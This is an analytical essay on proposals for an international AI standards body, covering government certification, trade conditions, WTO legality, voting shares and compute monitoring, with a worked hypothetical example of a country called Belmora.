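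If the argument from accidents is right, Chinese officials will tighten testing rules after a serious incident in China involving a Chinese model, even if American policy has not changed. Researchers could check this against the text of the coming law and see whether the law's definition of an incident matches anyone else's.

The EU's enforcement of its AI Act will be the best test of the argument from trading partners. If the European Commission fines an American developer or blocks a model, the company might lobby Congress for a matching federal law, or the White House might threaten tariffs until the Commission backs down, as the G7 did over the minimum tax.

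There is no direct evidence of what Beijing would do if American developers slowed down, because they haven't. Small steps could provide some evidence. The United States could hold back one model for a month of outside testing, publish the method and invite China to apply it to its next comparable model. If China refused, the United States would have lost only a month on one release.

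## How could an AI standards body make adoption worthwhile for outsiders?

Adopting an AI safety standard currently gains a government almost no access to foreign chips, models or customers, because the EU examines developers and the United States examines export controls. Several writers have proposed an international body that would judge how governments regulate AI and attach consequences to its judgments. The most detailed proposal is Trager and colleagues' 2023 plan for an International AI Organization (IAIO).

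### Certifying governments

The IAIO would write minimum standards for civilian AI and grant jurisdictional certification to countries that had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. Assessors would probably look at results as well as statutes, as FATF does with its 11 immediate outcomes. Each country's own regulator would still inspect developers.

Leaving inspections to national regulators protects secrets because international staff see much less. An inspector who knew enough about a frontier model to judge its safety would probably also learn how the developer had built it, and might pass that on to a rival state. International staff would still need some knowledge of the latest methods to write good standards, and Trager and colleagues accept that leading states will sometimes refuse to share it.

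The 2023 plan sketches three kinds of licence as an example of what the standards might require. One would cover any frontier model whose training takes more than about 10^24 operations, another the companies that train large models, and the third data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

Under these thresholds, a data centre too small to need a licence could train a model that needs one. If each chip ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, 900 chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 32 days. Trager and colleagues suggest that a limit on total computing speed might work better than a count of chips. There is no consensus on the threshold for models either. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^25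 operations.

Tying trade to certification would make the certificate valuable. Certified states would admit AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain had a certificate, and they could refuse to export chips and models to states without one. An AI regime could also copy the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups, which stops a buyer refused by one member from turning to another.

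### Making enforcement a condition of the certificate

Restricting trade with uncertified countries is costly, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that, after some lead time, a state could keep its certificate only if its laws contained these restrictions. A state that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its certificate, and the remaining certified states would then have to restrict trade with it.

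Governments normally have to act together to punish anyone, but here punishment would follow unless they agreed to change the rules.

Suppose a certified state's foreign AI dealings are worth 100, and it loses a fifth of the value of any dealings it has to replace. If 70% of them are with certified states, it loses 6 by enforcing the rules (a fifth of the other 30) and 14 by losing its certificate (a fifth of the 70), so it will enforce them. If only 30% are with certified states, these losses are reversed, and it will give up the certificate. Enforcing is the smaller loss whenever more than half of the state's dealings are with certified states.

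The duty to enforce also makes joining more expensive. In the model of adoption, it adds d(1 − s)A to the cost C, because the new member has to give up dealings with uncertified states. The adoption threshold becomes

s* = (C − B − R + d·A) / (2·d·A)

With the original values (C = 10, B = 2, R = 1, A = 100 and d = 0.2), the threshold is 27/40, or about 0.68, compared with 0.35 when adopters could trade with anyone.

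The rule therefore holds a large group together but makes it harder for a small one to grow. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version would take more political will to launch and could unravel if a key market left. In the example, if certified states accounted for 70% of everyone's dealings and a market worth 25% left, the share would fall to 45% and the others would have reason to stop enforcing. The lead time could help with the launch if founders agreed, for instance, that the duty to enforce begins only once certified states account for 70% of the world's AI trade.

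Some evidence suggests that trade conditions work. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. But governments may attach trade rules mainly to the treaties they already take seriously, which would produce the same pattern.

### Rewards, and who would supply them

In the December 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Trager keeps the basic design and names the suppliers that could help enforce it. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines from listed countries, Germany its optical equipment, South Korea its memory systems, and Japan and Taiwan their chip-making materials.

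According to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the article also proposes rewarding compliant states with advanced models, computing power and trade agreements. Rewards have an advantage over penalties in the early years because their value need not depend on how many states have already joined. In the earlier example, free open-weight models raised the adoption threshold to an impossible 1.4, even without a duty to enforce. A reward worth 5 would lower it to 0.4.

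However, the body's members have to supply the reward, and the United States and China hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. If both countries stayed out, the other members would have much less to offer. Trager thinks the body would still be worth founding, because American and Chinese companies would follow its rules to keep their customers and supplies in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf.

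That argument is hard to reconcile with certifying governments. If the United States had no certificate, members that applied the import rule strictly would have to refuse all American models, even those from careful developers. Few governments would cut their own firms off from those models. Trager writes only that members *could* refuse such imports, which leaves room for exceptions, but each exception would reduce the pressure on Washington to regulate.

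Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr avoid this problem by putting the conditions on companies. Under their proposal, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would open their combined markets only to developers that accepted testing before release and independent audits. An American developer could comply whatever its government did. But a state outside the group would gain nothing by regulating, just as it gains nothing from the EU by copying the AI Act.

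### Two plans that rely on the G20

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes that governments agree on the main risks and then write criteria for results, since detailed technical procedures would be obsolete within months. Panels of public and private experts would decide whether companies and states met the criteria. Compliance would bring market access and cooperation, while the consequences of non-compliance would grow more severe over time. Wagman doesn't say who would impose those consequences, though the proposed coalition would be as broad as the G20.

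Criteria for results are harder to write for AI than for money laundering. FATF's assessors can count investigations and confiscated assets, but when the aim is to prevent a rare catastrophe, a careless developer that has been lucky so far has the same record as a careful one. The panels would therefore have to look at procedures too.

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes a forum under the G20 that would write soft law. Its members would be the G20, any other state that is home to a large enough AI developer, and the developers themselves. Regulators would review one another, and investors would supposedly withdraw from members that fell short.

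SCSP also wants the forum to cover enough of the world economy that non-members follow its rules. But it describes no penalty or reward for them, and the conflicting studies of FATF's lists are a poor basis for expecting investors to provide either. Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* argues that FATF's penalty doesn't transfer easily to AI. Limits on access to advanced models or cloud computing might replace it, once the G7 countries had aligned their own policies.

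| Proposal | Who sets standards | Who checks | What outsiders lose | What they gain by adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | The IAIO, with regulators and firms | The IAIO certifies governments | AI sales to certified states, and possibly chips and models | Market access and help with monitoring |
| Trager, 2026 | Members of a body founded at a summit | The body, using laws and data from companies | AI trade with members | Models, computing power and trade agreements |
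| LaForge and Orr, in PYMNTS | A group of middle powers | Independent auditors | Market access, for companies that fall short | Nothing specific for governments |
| Wagman | A broad coalition such as the G20 | Expert panels assess companies and states | Rising costs of an unspecified kind | Trust, market access and cooperation |
| SCSP | Governments and large developers, by weighted vote | Members' regulators review one another | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

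### Can anyone trace a model through a supply chain?

The import rule in the 2023 plan covers any AI involved in developing a product. Taken literally, the rule would require a certified state to turn away a car if an engineer had used an uncertified model to design its brakes. Customs officers could not detect this by inspecting the car.

Trager and colleagues compare tracing AI to tracing timber. Responsibly harvested wood looks the same as any other, so the Forest Stewardship Council, a private certification body, has auditors follow it from one company to the next. Digital marks can similarly record where a file came from. But a software company can download a model in an afternoon, adapt it and remove the marks, which is easier than hiding truckloads of illegally logged wood.

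A narrower rule would be more practical. Importers could declare which model an AI product runs on and pay a large fine if they lied, and inspectors could concentrate on the biggest suppliers. The rule would miss small sellers, AI that engineers used in design, and models that users downloaded for themselves, since no importer would declare those downloads. But a rule that covered most of the trade by value might still be enough to put pressure on governments, which is the aim.

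### Would the restrictions breach trade law?

WTO members generally may not treat one member's goods worse than another's, and refusing a product because of how its home government regulates AI looks like exactly that. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions would nevertheless be lawful in principle. (They note that it is debatable whether existing trade law covers AI at all.)

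The WTO's agreements on goods and services both allow measures that are necessary to protect life or health, provided that they are not arbitrary discrimination or protectionism in disguise. To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges consider:

- how important its aim is;
- how much it contributes to that aim;
- how much it restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

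Trager and colleagues think that AI's dangers easily satisfy the point about importance, and that effective controls would probably pass the whole test. The last point seems to me harder to satisfy than they allow. A careful developer in an uncertified state could argue that the importing country should test its model instead of banning everything from that state.

The best reply is that testing a finished model isn't enough. As Scholefield and colleagues report, nobody yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and Britain's AI institute has said evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Somebody also has to check how the developer trains and guards the model, which is much easier for a regulator in the same country. The standards body could strengthen its legal position by letting a developer in an uncertified state accept international monitoring, but that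 developer would have less reason to press its own government for a law.

Trade law's presumption in favour of international standards could help too, but under the WTO's tuna-label ruling, standards set by a body that admits members only by invitation would not qualify. The presumption also covers only goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service.

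Governments could instead invoke the WTO's security exceptions, which let a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security. Despite that broad wording, a WTO panel held in 2019, in a dispute over Russian limits on transit from Ukraine, that judges may still check whether the exception applies. But a government that loses a case can often block the decision by appealing, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. This makes lawsuits less of a threat to the AI body, but it also leaves little protection for a small state that the body has listed unfairly.

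### Rules that outsiders did not write

In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their AI rules and share chips among themselves. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that states expected to comply should help shape the rules. Many developing countries are among the most exposed to AI risks because they have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic. Ryan would give the most exposed states a central role in setting testing and reporting standards, and would give certification powers to a body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition.

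The proposals give outsiders different amounts of influence. Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, but also seat other states and civil society. In the 2026 version, the United States and China would have permanent places in a core group that decides by consensus. According to Actualno, they would not be exempt from the rules. But if every decision needs consensus, either could block its own listing, unless the founders exclude a country under review from the vote.

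SCSP's voting rule favours countries with large developers. States would have twice as many votes in total as companies, divided in proportion to how many qualifying companies each state had, with every state counted as having at least one. Suppose the forum had 20 states and 12 companies with equal votes, and seven of the companies were American, four Chinese and one from the United Arab Emirates. The states' votes would be divided into 29 equal shares: seven for the United States, four for China and one for each of the other 18 states. The American government would hold about 16% of all votes and American companies another 19%. A member without a large developer would have about 2%, and an outsider would have none.

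FATF's history suggests that governments will adopt rules they had no vote on. The greater danger may be that the rules suit them badly. A country with no frontier developers could spend months writing a licensing law that applies to nobody, while its hospitals kept using untested AI. Shankar recommends regional organisations that adapt global standards to local risks. Letting outsiders comment on drafts, as FATF's regional bodies already do, would be an easy first step.

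Negotiations among many countries can be slow. Ryan recalls that negotiators spent a decade on a plan for verifying the ban on biological weapons before the United States rejected it in 2001, and concludes that work on AI should start early. But large groups can also agree quickly, as in 1944, when 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention on aviation in about a month.

### How would the body know that developers obey?

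Trager points out that adoption is easy to verify because laws are public, but FATF's record shows that laws are weak evidence of enforcement. Trager and colleagues still cite the spread of satisfactory laws as a sign that FATF's regime works, though they add that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

Under Trager's plan for monitoring, firms that rent out computing power would analyse activity on their systems and report violations, much as banks report suspicious payments. Because every member would impose the same duty, providers need not fear losing customers to competitors in other member states. Over time, the body could build a global register of computing power.

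Such data could expose an unlicensed training run, because thousands of chips working together for weeks are hard to hide from the company that owns them. The data would reveal much less about whether a licensed developer had tested its model honestly or ignored an alarming result. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would also be reporting on companies they have invested in, and in some cases on themselves. Trager admits that the system could not match nuclear inspections, and that finding secret government programmes would require chip tracking and site visits.

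Assessors could learn more by examining the regulator's work. They might pick a licensed model at random and ask for the test results, the regulator's questions and any changes it had demanded. A regulator that had issued the licence without reading the application would struggle to fake these records at short notice.

If a small state had no regulator able to do that work, the IAIO would offer to monitor companies directly, while the state kept the power to punish them. This would cost less than a new agency and might be more convincing. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared its inspections to those of a lift company, which would reassure more people than inspections by the building's owner.

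### One importing country, from listing to certification

Belmora is a hypothetical country with no frontier developers and one data centre large enough to need a licence. It imports $400 million of AI products, services and chips each year, $280 million of it from certified states. It also sells $50 million of AI software, $40 million of it to certified states. Whenever it has to replace a supplier or customer, it loses a fifth of the value of that business.

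Suppose the standards body finds that Belmora, a fictional state, has no AI law and lists it as lacking one. Certified states then stop trading AI with Belmora, so its government decides to seek a certificate.

| Step | What happens | Cost to Belmora |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Certified suppliers and customers leave | $64 million a year until certification |
| New law | Parliament passes licensing rules | $2 million, once |
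| Supervision | The body monitors companies for a fee, and a small national office imposes penalties | $7 million a year |
| Data centre | It checks its customers, and some leave | $5 million a year |
| Trade rules | Belmora stops trading AI with uncertified states | $26 million a year |
| Assessment visit | Officials prepare records and host assessors | $1 million, once |

Belmora pays $38 million a year if it is certified and $64 million if it stays on the list, so it has good reason to seek the certificate. It would still be better off if the body had never existed, unless the rules make AI at home safer by an amount worth at least $38 million a year. Most of the $38 million comes from enforcing the standard against other countries, while regulating its own companies costs fairly little.

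If the reforms and the assessment take two years, Belmora also loses $128 million while it is on the list waiting for its certificate. An extra year of waiting for assessors would cost more than nine years of supervision, so a body that lists countries quickly also needs enough staff to certify them quickly.

The certificate restores Belmora's trade only if the large markets accept it. After an audit in 2016, ICAO helped organise experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train aviation officials in Kyrgyzstan, and the country resolved a serious safety concern. Its airlines still stayed on the EU's list until June 2026. Trager and colleagues expect some states to run their own assessments alongside the IAIO's, and one of those states could keep Belmora's software out in the same way.

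The result also depends on where Belmora buys its AI. Suppose $240 million of its purchases came from uncertified states and $160 million from certified ones. Staying on the list would cost Belmora $40 million a year, while the certificate would cost $62 million because it would have to give up its main suppliers. Belmora would stay on the list even if the body monitored its companies for free. To change that decision, members would have to offer Belmora more than $22 million a year in computing power or other help, or first persuade one of its main suppliers to get certified.
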